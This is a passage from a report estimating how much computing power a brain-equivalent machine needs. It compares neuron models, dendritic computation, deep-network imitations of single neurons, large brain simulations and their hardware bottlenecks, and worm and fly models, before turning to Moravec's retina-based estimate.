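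Izhikevich nonetheless considered this one of the worst models to use in simulations, because real neurons do many things it can't. Under a steady input, for example, the commonest type of excitatory neuron in the cortex fires more and more slowly. Most cortical neurons also take longer to fire when their input is weak, and some fire in bursts. He listed 20 such behaviours, and showed that a model he had introduced in *Simple model of spiking neurons* (2003) could produce all of them with suitable settings. It adds a second variable, u, which pulls the voltage back down after activity:

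v′ = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

u′ = a(bv − u)

The prime marks a rate of change per millisecond. When v reaches 30 millivolts, the program records a spike, resets v to a value c and adds d to u. The constants a, b, c and d determine which kind of neuron the model imitates. Izhikevich counted 13 operations per millisecond for each neuron, which comes to 1.3e15 FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons.

The Hodgkin-Huxley model, from 1952, represents the channels in the membrane that produce the spike:

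C V′ = I − g₁m³h(V − E₁) − g₂n⁴(V − E₂) − g₃(V − E₃)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and the three subtracted terms are the sodium, potassium and general leak currents. Each g is the maximum conductance of one type of channel, and each E is the voltage at which that channel's current stops. The variables m, h and n describe how far the channels' gates have opened. Each gate has its own equation, with exponentials that take about ten operations each. Tracing the shape of every spike also requires steps of about 0.1 milliseconds. Izhikevich counted 120 operations per step, which makes 1,200 per millisecond and 1.2e17 FLOP/s for the brain. That is 92 times the figure for his own model, with a factor of ten due to the shorter step and a factor of about nine due to the extra arithmetic.

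| Model | What it tracks | FLOPs per step | Time step | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold unit | Firing rate | 1 | 10 ms | 1e13 |
| Integrate-and-fire | Voltage | 5 | 1 ms | 5e14 |
| Izhikevich | Voltage and recovery | 13 | 1 ms | 1.3e15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | Voltage and three kinds of gate | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1.2e17 |

Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2020) dispute this ranking in *On the accuracy and computational cost of spiking neuron implementation*. They looked for the simulation settings that best balanced accuracy against the use of computing resources. They found that the Hodgkin-Huxley model was the most accurate and used few resources, while Izhikevich's model used the most. They concluded that FLOP counts are a poor guide to the resources a simulation needs in practice.

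The computing power required depends heavily on the time step. If Izhikevich's model needed steps of 0.1 milliseconds to be accurate enough, its total would rise to 1.3e16 FLOP/s. Hansel and colleagues reported in 1998 that networks of integrate-and-fire neurons can need steps of around 0.001 milliseconds to reproduce how the neurons synchronise. With steps that short, even the five-operation model would take 5e17 FLOP/s, more than the table gives for Hodgkin-Huxley. Chris Eliasmith, however, typically uses steps of one millisecond, and his simulations recognise digits and predict sequences of them.

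The totals could also be much too high, because a program may not need to decide at every step whether a neuron fires. Paul Christiano suggested letting inputs accumulate over several steps and then working out which spikes they would have produced. Rahul Sarpeshkar seems to have counted 1,200 FLOPs only when a neuron fires. At one spike per second per neuron, that comes to 1.2e14 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the Hodgkin-Huxley figure, but the program would need a way to tell, with little computation, when a neuron is about to fire.

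Carlsmith thinks a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron is probably more than the brain's tasks require. He treats Izhikevich's model as a reasonable default and allows 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s for firing decisions, the same range he gives for synapses. Adding the two therefore at most doubles the total. His main doubt is about dendrites, which none of these four models includes.

### What the branches could add

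In a point neuron model, every input goes straight to the cell body. In real dendrites, two inputs on the same branch can have a combined effect larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects, and branches can produce spikes of their own. Moore and colleagues found in 2017 that dendrites in living animals spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies. Spikes use a lot of energy, so those in dendrites presumably serve some function.

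Dario Amodei suggested to Carlsmith that the tree shape of dendrites limits how much computation they can add. On this view, each stretch of dendrite adds up its own inputs and passes the sum through a nonlinear function (one whose output isn't proportional to its input). A tree can't have more junctions than tips, so a neuron can't have more of these nonlinear steps than inputs.

A point neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,010 FLOPs if each addition takes 1 FLOP and each nonlinear function takes 10, which is a generous allowance. If the inputs are divided among ten dendritic subunits, each subunit needs 110 FLOPs to add its 100 inputs and apply its own nonlinear function. The cell body needs another 20 to add the ten results and apply its function. The total is 1,120 FLOPs, only 11% more than for the point neuron. Even with one subunit for every input, the total would be about 12 times the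 point neuron's.

However, this calculation adds all 1,000 inputs at every step. If each input receives one spike per second, a program that adds an input only when it receives a spike does about one addition per millisecond, so the nonlinear functions make up nearly all of its computation.

| Neuron with 1,000 inputs | FLOPs per step, adding every input | FLOPs per step, adding only arriving spikes |
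|---|---|---|
| No subunits | 1,010 | 11 |
| 10 subunits | 1,120 | 121 |
| 100 subunits | 2,110 | 1,111 |

In the right-hand column, ten subunits multiply the computation required by 11, and a hundred multiply it by about 100. For 1e11 neurons and one-millisecond steps, a hundred subunits require 1.1e17 FLOP/s, about the same as Hodgkin-Huxley. The tree argument is therefore reassuring only if the estimate already includes computation for every synapse at every step.

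A program might save computation by skipping the subunits that have received no recent input. The savings depend on how long an input's effect lasts. The current through NMDA receptors, one of the main sources of nonlinear behaviour in dendrites, fades over about 70 milliseconds in one widely used model. A neuron that receives 1,000 spikes per second receives about 70 in that time. If it has ten subunits, nearly all of them would still be responding, and if it has a hundred, about half would be, so skipping the rest would only halve the computation.

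The number of subunits therefore matters a good deal, and some evidence suggests it is small. In 2003, Poirazi and colleagues compared two simple networks as stand-ins for a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell type of the cortex. A one-layer network explained 82% of the variation in the simulated neuron's response, and one with a second layer for dendritic subunits explained 94%. Stephen Baccus, a neuroscientist who studies the retina, recalled an estimate that about five subunits would be enough. Shaul Druckmann was not persuaded by arguments of this kind. Spikes can also travel back from the cell body into the dendrites, so information flows both ways through the dendritic tree.

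### A deep network that imitates one neuron

The best-known evidence that modeling dendrites takes far more computation comes from *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2020 preprint published in revised form in *Neuron* in 2021. Beniaguev, Segev and London asked how large an artificial network has to be to predict what one cortical neuron will do.

Beniaguev and colleagues used artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation, built by Hay and colleagues in 2011, of a large pyramidal neuron from the part of a rat's cortex that handles touch. The simulation divides the dendrites into many compartments, each with up to 12 kinds of ion channel, and solves thousands of equations to track the voltage in all of them. Beniaguev and colleagues gave it random input spikes, at rates of up to 8,000 excitatory and 8,000 inhibitory spikes per second, and it fired about once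 a second on average. They then trained the networks to predict, from the input spikes alone, the voltage at the cell body and whether the neuron would spike in each millisecond.

They first checked the method on an integrate-and-fire neuron, which a network with a single hidden unit predicted almost perfectly. The pyramidal neuron was much harder to predict. They searched through many deep and wide fully connected networks without finding a good fit. They then found one with a temporal convolutional network, which applies the same weights to a sliding window of recent input. It had seven layers of 128 channels each.

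This network explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage. Its AUC for predicting spikes was 0.9911, meaning that when given one random millisecond with a spike and one without, it rated the first as more likely to contain a spike 99.11% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptors. The current through one of these receptors depends on the local voltage, which neighbouring synapses also affect, so a spike's effect depends on recent activity nearby. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed this mechanism, and increased the input to keep the neuron firing at the same rate, a single layer of 128 units was enough, scoring 0.9913 and explaining 95.0% of the variation in voltage. A single branch with nine NMDA synapses needed only four hidden units. The deep network was necessary only when these synapses covered the whole dendritic tree.

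Carlsmith worked out how much computation the seven-layer network takes. The network has 1,278 inputs, and each layer uses the previous 35 milliseconds of its input. The first layer performs 1,278 × 35 × 128, or 5.7 million, multiply-and-add pairs per millisecond. The other six perform 6 × 128 × 35 × 128, or 3.4 million. The total is nearly 1e7 pairs per millisecond, or about 2e10 FLOP/s. For 1e11 neurons it is 2e21 FLOP/s, more than ten thousand times the Hodgkin-Huxley figure. Carlsmith's very rough guess is that the simulation the network imitates takes even more, perhaps 1e24 FLOP/s.

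Accounts of the result usually give the network's size in artificial neurons, or units, rather than its computation in FLOPs. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a page from the authors' research centre at the Hebrew University, reports that imitating one cortical neuron took 600 to 900 artificial ones. The network's seven layers of 128 units make 896, near the top of that range. But each unit performs about 10,000 multiplications per millisecond, so counting units greatly understates the network's computation.

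Most of the first layer's multiplications are by zero, because at most about 16 of the 1,278 inputs carry a spike in any millisecond. Skipping them would reduce the total of 2e21 FLOP/s by a factor of two to three. Not treating all 1e11 neurons as large pyramidal cells would reduce it more. The most common neurons in the cerebellum, for example, are tiny and have only a few inputs. Applying the network to only the 16 billion neurons of the cortex gives 3e20 FLOP/s.

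Human neurons may need a more detailed model than rat neurons. Gidon and colleagues described spikes in the dendrites of human cortical neurons in 2020. Idan Segev, a co-author of the deep network study, proposed using network depth to compare species (quoted in Medical Xpress, 2021). If one neuron needed seven layers and another nine, he suggested, the difference would measure their relative processing power.

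That proposal assumes that the size of the network reflects what the neuron does, and there are two reasons to doubt it. The first is that training finds a network that works, but not necessarily the smallest one. Beniaguev and colleagues call their result an upper bound. They expected other designs to do better and released their data so that people could look for them.

The second is that imitating something can take far more computation than the thing itself performs, as when a chip is simulated transistor by transistor. Even if it takes a seven-layer network to predict a neuron's behavior, the neuron may be unable to do the other tasks that network can do. The authors suggested testing this directly by trying to teach a real pyramidal neuron something a network of this size can learn, such as classifying handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that neurons do a great deal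 of useful computation. Christiano was very skeptical that a single neuron could do it.

The paper also points out that, unlike in ordinary deep learning, learning in the modeled neuron changes only the input synapses, while the cell's biology fixes the weights of the network's later layers. The millions of weights therefore describe one fixed function, which a simpler formula might describe just as well, rather than storing what the brain has learned.

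### The same accuracy from a smaller network

A much smaller model exists. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) used the data that Beniaguev and colleagues had released and tried to reach the same accuracy with a design closer to a real neuron.

The model has about 20 memory units, each of which fades at its own rate, much as voltages and chemical concentrations do in a cell. Every millisecond, a small network with one hidden layer uses the current inputs and memories to update the memories. A weighted sum of the memories then gives the voltage and the probability of a spike. The original network had no such memory, so it had to reconstruct the neuron's state from a long window of past input at every step.

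The model passed the 0.991 mark with 53,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with about 10 million for the convolutional network. A standard recurrent network, which also carries memories forward, needed 266,000. In a second version, Spieler and colleagues added up the inputs on each of 45 artificial branches and gave only those sums to the hidden layer. This version needed 8,104 parameters, and a trimmed one with 5,329 still passed the mark.

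Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per one-millisecond step, so the 53,000-parameter model needs about 106,000 FLOPs per millisecond. That is 1.1e8 FLOP/s per neuron, or 1.1e19 FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons. The version with branches needs about 16,000 FLOPs per millisecond, plus up to 9,000 to make the input at each of its 4,500 synapses fade, which gives around 2e18 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The same calculation for the original network, with its 10 million parameters, gives 2e21 FLOP/s, which agrees with Carlsmith's figure.

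A better design cut the estimate by a factor of about a thousand with no loss of accuracy. The 2e21 figure therefore reflects the inefficiency of the first network that worked rather than the computation that dendrites require. The smaller figure is still well above the estimates for point neurons. It is more than ten times the Hodgkin-Huxley total, but it also includes computation at the synapses, which the Hodgkin-Huxley total leaves out. For the cortex's 16 billion neurons alone, it is about 3e17, not far above the top of Carlsmith's range.

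The success of the branched version also supports part of the tree argument. Simply adding up the inputs within each branch made the model hardly any worse, which suggests that most of the nonlinear behaviour arises when branches combine. This simplification worked only when neighbouring inputs in the data stayed together on the artificial branches.

Simpler models performed much worse. Spieler and colleagues fitted an integrate-and-fire neuron to the same data and reached an AUC of only 0.912. A version of their own model with one memory unit and no hidden layer reached 0.926. They found that a good fit requires 10 to 20 memory units, whereas Izhikevich's model has two variables and Hodgkin-Huxley has four.

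They also trained larger versions on machine learning tasks. In one task, the model receives an image one pixel at a time and has to decide whether a path connects two dots. A single artificial neuron got 77% of these right, compared with 50% for guessing. But they caution against drawing conclusions about what real neurons can learn, since the training method is biologically implausible and these versions were larger than the ones that fit the rat neuron.

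### What accurate prediction can establish

The difference between 0.912 and 0.991 matters for this estimate only if the brain's tasks depend on it. Beniaguev and colleagues chose the higher figure as their standard of a good fit, but nobody has shown that a brain built from less accurate model neurons would perform worse.

Even a score of 0.991 leaves room for many errors. The threshold used to turn the network's probabilities into spikes gives a false alarm in 0.2% of the milliseconds without a spike. A neuron that fires once a second has 999 such milliseconds, so the network produces about two false alarms for every real spike. Some of these must be near misses, since a spike predicted one millisecond late counts as both a miss and a false alarm. If an error of one millisecond is harmless, the test is too strict, and a model that needs less computation might be enough.

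Neuroscientists still disagree about whether the brain relies on the exact timing of spikes or mainly on how many arrive over some period. In a large simulation in 2007, Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman changed a single spike among millions, and within half a second the whole network was firing differently. Real brains work despite constant noise that shifts their spikes, so most of their work seems unlikely to depend on each spike. Carlsmith guesses that firing rates are enough in many contexts, though not all.

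A common standard requires a model to match a neuron only as well as the neuron matches itself when an experimenter repeats the same input. In a 2012 review, Richard Naud and Wulfram Gerstner reported that simple spiking models predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal neurons. But the experimenters injected current directly into the cell bodies of neurons in a dish. This bypasses most of what dendrites do, so the test can't show whether a model without dendrites is missing anything.

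To test the dendrites properly, one would need to know which synapses received spikes and when, and nobody can yet measure that reliably in a living brain. Poirazi, Beniaguev and Spieler therefore all used simulated neurons as their targets. Their results show how far one can compress a detailed simulation, but not whether the simulation was right. Druckmann doubts that the usual detailed models capture everything a neuron does.

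A model can also score high and still make errors that matter. Baccus described a model that predicts most of a neuron's signals correctly but misses the ones that indicate a tiger in the bushes. Carlsmith compares this to predicting the volume and turn-taking of a conversation without being able to produce a meaningful sentence. Conversely, a low score may reflect errors that don't matter, since two neurons could send different spikes that mean the same thing, like "hello" and "good day".

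It would be better to test whether a model performs the neuron's function, but in most of the brain nobody knows what that function is. The cases where it is known tend to favour simple models. About 30 neurons in a crab's stomach produce the rhythms that move the stomach's muscles, and Hodgkin-Huxley neurons without branches reproduce those rhythms. In 2004, Astrid Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-neuron model of this circuit and found that very different settings gave nearly the same output. In locusts, one neuron helps the animal avoid collisions by carrying out what look like a logarithm, an addition and a multiplication. Its dendrites do this through complex biophysics, but a computer could do the same arithmetic in a few operations.

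Researchers may have solved these cases first because they were easy. Eve Marder, who studies the crab circuit, told Carlsmith that its biology also lets it move smoothly between modes of operation, which most models of it can't do. The experts he consulted also disagreed about how much detail a model needs. Anthony Zador thought something like an integrate-and-fire model would be enough for the brain's information processing, while Stephen Larson, after working on the worm simulation, thought that unlikely. Erik De Schutter observed that many of the field's common simplifications have no solid scientific basis and persist largely out of habit.

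## Checking the count against simulations of real brains

Researchers have been simulating large networks of neurons for decades, and the results can test the mechanistic method. A simulation's running time indicates how much computing power its level of detail needs in practice. Comparing its behavior with the animal's can help answer the harder question of how much detail is enough.

### The 2008 table of levels

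The best-known estimates for different levels of detail come from the roadmap for whole brain emulation that Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. For each level, they multiply the number of items a program has to update by the FLOPs per update and the number of updates per second. Their population model, for example, has 1e8 groups of neurons with 1e13 connections between them. Updating each connection 100 times a second, at one FLOP per update, takes 1e15 FLOP/s.

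| Level of detail | Items to update | FLOPs per update | Updates per second | Published FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 1e13 connections | 1 | 100 | 1e15 |
| Spiking neurons | 1e11 neurons, 1e15 connections | 10 | 1,000 | 1e18 |
| Electrical activity within neurons | 1e15 compartments | 1,000 per millisecond | 10,000 | 1e22 |
| Metabolites | 1e18 quantities | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1e25 |
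| Locations of protein complexes | 1e21 quantities | 1,000 | 1e6 | 1e30 |
| Single molecules | 1e25 molecules | 1,000 | 1e15 | 1e43 |

The table's assumptions for spiking neurons give about 1e19 FLOP/s, ten times the published 1e18. Ten FLOPs for each of 1e15 connections, 1,000 times a second, comes to 1e19 FLOP/s, and ten FLOPs for each of 1e11 neurons at the same rate adds only 1e15. The published figure would follow from 1e14 connections, or from one FLOP per connection, but the table assumes neither. Its program would also update every connection each millisecond. If it updated each connection only when a spike arrived, once a second on average, ten FLOPs per connection would come to 1e16 FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range.

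The row for electrical activity mixes up its time units. The 1,000 FLOPs covers simulating one compartment, a short stretch of a neuron, for a millisecond. The table multiplies this by 10,000 steps per second instead of 1,000 milliseconds per second, so the total should be 1e21, not 1e22. An appendix to the roadmap gives 1.2e18 for nearly the same model, with 1e11 neurons of 10,000 compartments each and 1,200 FLOPs per compartment. But Izhikevich, the source of the 1,200 figure, counted it per millisecond, so the total per second should be 1.2e21. Correcting both totals reduces the difference between them from a factor of more than 8,000 to a factor of 1.2.

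Sandberg and Bostrom mainly wanted to know when computers would be fast enough, and they estimated that a factor of ten moves the date by only about five years. Errors of this size matter more to anyone who compares their 1e18 with Carlsmith's 1e15 and assumes the gap reflects a disagreement about the brain.

### What large simulations have taken

The roadmap also describes early simulations. Izhikevich ran his network of 1e11 neurons in 2005 on a cluster of 27 processors. Mikael Djurfeldt and colleagues simulated columns of cortex with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons on an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer, and a team at IBM used a Blue Gene to simulate 8 million of Izhikevich's simpler neurons.

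Zanichelli and colleagues describe two later simulations at human scale. In one, from 2021, Yamaura, Yamazaki and colleagues simulated a cerebellum on Japan's K computer. In the other, Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs), using brain scans to set how densely different regions connect. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) describes the most recent run in the table, which simulated 32 areas of a macaque's visual cortex, using one square millimetre to represent each area.

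| Year | Network | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Hardware | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Human-scale | 1e11 | 1e15 | Spiking | 27 processors | 4.3 million |
| 2006 | Columns of cortex | 2.2e7 | 1.1e10 | Hodgkin-Huxley, 6 compartments | Blue Gene, 1.15e13 FLOP/s | 5,942 |
| 2007 | Generic | 8e6 | 5e10 | Izhikevich | 4,096 Blue Gene processors | 10 |
| 2021 | Human-scale cerebellum | 6.8e10 | 5.4e12 | Integrate-and-fire | K computer, 1.13e16 FLOP/s | 578 |
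| 2024 | Human brain | 8.6e10 | 4.8e13 | Integrate-and-fire | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |
| 2025 | Macaque visual cortex | 4.1e6 | 2.4e10 | Spiking, without branches | 32 V100 chips | 15 |

The K computer run shows how to turn such a result into an estimate for the brain. The machine could perform 1.13e16 FLOP/s and needed 578 seconds to simulate one second, so it did at most 6.5e18 FLOPs per simulated second. Dividing by the 68 billion simulated neurons gives 9.6e7 FLOPs per neuron, and multiplying by the brain's 86 billion neurons gives 8.3e18 FLOP/s for a whole brain in real time.

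This estimate would change a lot if it were scaled by synapses instead of neurons. The simulated cerebellum, with its many tiny cells, had only about 80 synapses per neuron. The same run used up to 1.2e6 FLOPs per synapse, so scaling to the usual 1e14 to 1e15 synapses gives 1.2e20 to 1.2e21 FLOP/s. The roadmap reports that synapses or compartments account for most of the computation in large simulations, which favours scaling by synapses, but estimates from this one run can differ by more than a factor of 100 depending on how it is scaled.

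The slowdown is also easy to overlook. For the 2006 run, the roadmap divides the machine's speed by the number of neurons to get about 0.5 million FLOP/s per neuron, which scales to 4.5e16 FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons. But the machine took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second, so simulating a brain in real time would take 5,942 times as much, or 2.7e20 FLOP/s.

A more basic problem is that these figures are based on the machine's capacity, and nobody reports how much arithmetic it actually did. Izhikevich's run suggests that the difference is large. His 27 processors ran at 3 GHz for 50 days, or 3.5e17 clock cycles, to simulate one second of activity. That is 3.5e17 operations at one per cycle, or 1.4e18 at a generous four. The run covered 1e15 synapses, far more than any other in the table, and the total includes the work of regenerating the network's anatomy at every step. The K computer's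 capacity-based figure per synapse is 900 to 3,500 times as high, which is probably too large a gap for differences between the neuron models to explain.

Zanichelli and colleagues avoid the problem by counting the operations in the equations. For each mouse neuron, they get 0.3 million FLOP/s with an integrate-and-fire model and 4 million with a five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model. If human neurons needed the same, 86 billion of them would take 2.6e16 to 3.4e17 FLOP/s. They count an update to every synapse at every time step, but think that updating synapses only for spikes could cut the computation by a factor of around a hundred. That would bring the integrate-and-fire total down to about 3e14 FLOP/s.

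So the large simulations do not contradict estimates around 1e15 FLOP/s. But they do show that a machine with that speed is unlikely to simulate a brain in real time with existing software, even with the simplest spiking neurons.

### Why memory and data movement set the speed

The macaque simulation needed only a tiny fraction of its hardware's arithmetic capacity. Its 32 V100 chips, at up to 1e14 FLOP/s each, could have done about 1.2e10 FLOPs per neuron for each simulated second. An integrate-and-fire neuron takes five operations per step, or 50,000 per second with steps of 0.1 milliseconds. Each neuron in the model also has about 5,900 synapses. If each synapse received ten spikes per second and each spike took one addition, that would add 59,000 operations per second. The equations therefore needed roughly a hundred-thousandth of the chips' capacity. A V100 reaches its top speed only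 on low-precision matrix arithmetic, but even at a tenth of that speed, the equations would have needed only about a ten-thousandth of the capacity.

The chips are waiting for data. When a neuron fires, the program has to look up the neuron's outgoing synapses, fetch their weights from memory and add each weight to a running total. A V100 can read about 9e11 bytes per second from its memory. If each synapse takes up 8 bytes, as the 2008 roadmap assumes for spiking networks, the V100 can fetch at most about 1e11 synapses per second. With one addition per synapse, it does at most about 1e11 FLOP/s, a thousandth of its maximum. AI programs get much closer to the maximum because they can use each number many times after fetching it.

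A network spread over many chips also has to send spikes between them. A chip can't safely compute far ahead until it knows which neurons on other chips have fired, so it spends time waiting for short messages. Golosio and colleagues call this communication the main bottleneck in large simulations of neurons without branches. In 2007 the IBM team got within a factor of ten of real time, partly by combining all the spikes that one part of the machine had to send to another into a single message.

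In Lu's simulation, raising the average firing rate from 7 to 30 spikes per second less than doubled the running time. Much of the running time must therefore be spent on work that doesn't depend on the number of spikes, such as updating neurons and coordinating the chips. At the rates Carlsmith assumes, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the program would presumably run only a little faster than it did at 7, even though 7 to 70 times fewer spikes would pass through synapses.

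Memory also limits the size of a simulation. In 2009, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues at IBM simulated 1.6 billion neurons and nearly 9 trillion synapses, which filled nearly all of their supercomputer's 144 terabytes of memory. The largest network that Golosio and colleagues ran had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs. Each GPU has 64 gigabytes of memory and held 2.53 billion synapses, or one for every 25 bytes. At that density, simulating a brain with 1e14 synapses would take about 40,000 GPUs, and one with 1e15 would take about 400,000, even if the synapses required very little arithmetic.

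Golosio and colleagues expect their program to handle a network about the size of the human cortex, with 2e10 neurons and 1e14 synapses, on JUPITER, a German exascale supercomputer (one that performs at least 1e18 FLOP/s). They base this projection partly on tests in which four GPUs built only their own share of a much larger network, without simulating any activity.

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought storing a brain's connections would be feasible within the foreseeable future, and saw speed as the more serious obstacle. Since then, processor speed has grown about threefold every two years, while the rate at which processors can read memory has grown only 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 with El Capitan, a recent American supercomputer. El Capitan does about 42,400 times as much arithmetic per second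 but has only 540 times as much memory. Its 1.74e18 FLOP/s exceeds the roadmap's estimate for a spiking network, but its 5.4 petabytes of memory are less than the 8 petabytes the roadmap estimates for such a network.

Some of these limits come from the design of ordinary computers. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate some features of the brain's organisation, compute mostly when spikes arrive. Intel's neuromorphic system Hala Point holds 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, or about 110 synapses per neuron, so memory for synapses seems to be scarce even in this system.

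### Whether simulated brains behave like real ones

None of the runs above shows that its level of detail is enough to do what a brain does. Yamaura and colleagues tested their simulated cerebellum on one reflex, in which the eyes follow a moving scene. Its output neurons fired at rates that varied between 50 and 80 spikes per second, while animal studies report 20 to 100. Lu and colleagues compared their simulation with scans of a person looking at pictures, and found a correlation of 0.75 between simulated and measured activity across the cortex. But they had adjusted the model's parameters to fit scans of that kind, and a scan averages over huge numbers of neurons, so a much coarser model might have matched the scans as well.

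More detail doesn't solve this problem. The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort that began in 2005, eventually built a model of rat cortex with 4.2 million neurons, each with many compartments and realistic ion channels. The model's activity resembles recordings from living animals in several respects. But the project's researchers had to infer most of the wiring from the shapes of neurons, and very different settings can produce similar activity, as they do in models of the crab's stomach circuit. In 2025 researchers in Japan and the United States used the Fugaku supercomputer to run a detailed model of the whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. This simulation is a larger feat of computing, but it doesn't see, learn or control a body as a mouse's cortex does.

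Smaller animals are a fairer test because computing power hardly limits simulations of them. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons by the usual count, and researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986. At 1e6 FLOP/s per neuron, the top of Carlsmith's range, its nervous system would need about 3e8 FLOP/s, which any laptop can supply. A single V100 could give each neuron 3e11 FLOP/s, more than ten times what Beniaguev and colleagues' deep network uses to imitate a rat's pyramidal cell.

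Yet nobody has a complete working model of the worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can reproduce basic crawling, but in its main simulation the nervous system drives the body without sensory feedback. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds that feedback. It has 136 detailed neurons and 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards a simulated chemical as real worms do. It doesn't yet include the worm's other neurons or behaviours. An online introduction to the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 acknowledges a common complaint from sceptics, "Still no convincing digital worm", and replies that there was no computer model of the worm in 2005.

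Worm simulations mainly lack data. The BAAIWorm team could check only five types of neuron against electrical recordings, and they adjusted the synapse strengths until the network's activity looked right. The wiring diagram doesn't give these strengths or show every route a signal can take. In 2023 Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because some neurons affect each other through chemicals that travel outside synapses. No worm simulation includes these chemicals. Leaving them out can make a model wrong even about which neurons influence which, though the finding doesn't show that modeling them would take much computation.

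The best result so far for simple neuron models comes from the fruit fly. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues built a model of its brain from a new wiring diagram, with more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. (Shiu is also a co-author of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, the source for the results here.) The model used integrate-and-fire neurons, all with the same properties, and based the strength of each connection on the number of synapses in it. Shiu's team had to fit only the overall scale for synaptic strength, which they chose so that stimulating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second drove a neuron that extends the mouthparts to about 80% of its maximum rate.

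They then used the model to predict the effects of activating or silencing particular neurons in the circuits for feeding and for grooming the antennae. Of the 164 predictions they could compare with experiments on real flies, 91% were correct. One prediction was that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding. In a separate study, Sapkal and colleagues used the model to identify circuits that make a walking fly stop.

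This is evidence that very simple simulated neurons can be enough, at least in some circuits. By Izhikevich's count, simulating a human brain with neurons about this simple would take 5e14 FLOP/s. But the tests were mostly of which neurons drive or suppress which others, and the wiring may largely determine that regardless of how the neurons work. The simulated neurons are silent unless something stimulates them, their synapses never change, and the model has no body. A 91% score on feeding and grooming is weak evidence of how well such neurons would do at navigation or learning.

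Lappalainen and colleagues left out even the spikes. Their 2024 model covers about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system, and each one passes on a continuously varying signal. They took the wiring from electron microscopy and set the unknown properties of each cell type, such as how fast its voltage fades, by training the model to detect motion in film clips. The trained model matched real neurons in ways it had not been trained to, including which cells respond to light or dark and which directions of motion they prefer. It did much worse with the wrong wiring or when excitatory and inhibitory connections were mixed up. Correct wiring and simple neurons seem to be enough for this one function. But real neurons in this part of the fly's brain often communicate without spikes, so the result may not carry over to the cortex.

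A few models also control a body. NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body with 65 segments, followed another fly when connected to the visual model of Lappalainen and colleagues. For larval zebrafish, Liu and colleagues built a network in which each unit stands for the average activity of many neurons, as in the coarsest row of the 2008 table. It controlled a swimming robot that used vision to hold its position in moving water. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) got a simulated fly to walk and fly realistically with an ordinary artificial neural network. That network doesn't copy the fly's wiring, so its success is evidence about the computation these movements need, but not about how much detail a brain model needs.

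Researchers could find the necessary level of detail more directly by simplifying a model that works. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed starting from a "gold standard" simulation at the highest possible resolution and removing detail until its behaviour changed. Zanichelli and colleagues want to do something similar in worms, fish and flies before anyone attempts a mammal. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, a human brain emulation is probably still a few decades away. The BAAIWorm team has already tried a small version of the experiment. When they removed the branches from the simulated worm's neurons, it moved forward less well. But they had tuned the synapses with the branches in place, so a worm tuned without them might have crawled just as well.

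## Scaling up from the retina

The functional method takes the FLOP/s of a machine that does the job of one part of the brain and multiplies it by a scaling factor, such as how many times heavier the whole brain is than that part. If the machine uses 1e9 FLOP/s and the brain is 10,000 times larger by the chosen measure, the estimate is 1e13 FLOP/s. This method doesn't require deciding how much detail a model of a neuron needs.

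The best-known estimate of this kind starts from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers can show it images and record the signals that leave it. Markus Meister, a neuroscientist who studies the retina, told Open Philanthropy that it is probably the best understood part of the brain. Even so, artificial retinas worked very poorly, and people with the implants could not read. Meister blamed the electrodes, which stimulate many nerve fibres at once, rather than any difficulty in computing the right signals.

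### What the retina does

About 95 million rods and 5 million cones turn light into electrical signals. The signals pass through layers of intermediate cells to the retinal ganglion cells, about a million neurons whose axons form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell responds to light in one small patch of the image, called its receptive field. In one common type, light at the centre of the patch makes the cell fire faster and light around the centre makes it fire more slowly. The cell therefore responds strongly to a bright spot on a dark background but only weakly to uniform light. Ganglion cells also tend to fire most when the light has just changed. As a result, the optic nerve carries mainly information about edges and movement.

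### Moravec's estimate

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, treats the retina as a million detectors of edges and motion, one for each fibre of the optic nerve. Robot vision programs took about 100 computer instructions per detection, and the retina seems to process about ten images per second:

1e6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1e9 instructions per second

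He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 1e14 instructions per second for the whole brain. An instruction isn't always a FLOP, since some instructions only move or compare data, but that difference is small compared with the other uncertainties. The figure of ten images per second is also approximate. People stop seeing separate images at roughly that rate, but they can still see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second. Using 50 would raise both totals fivefold.

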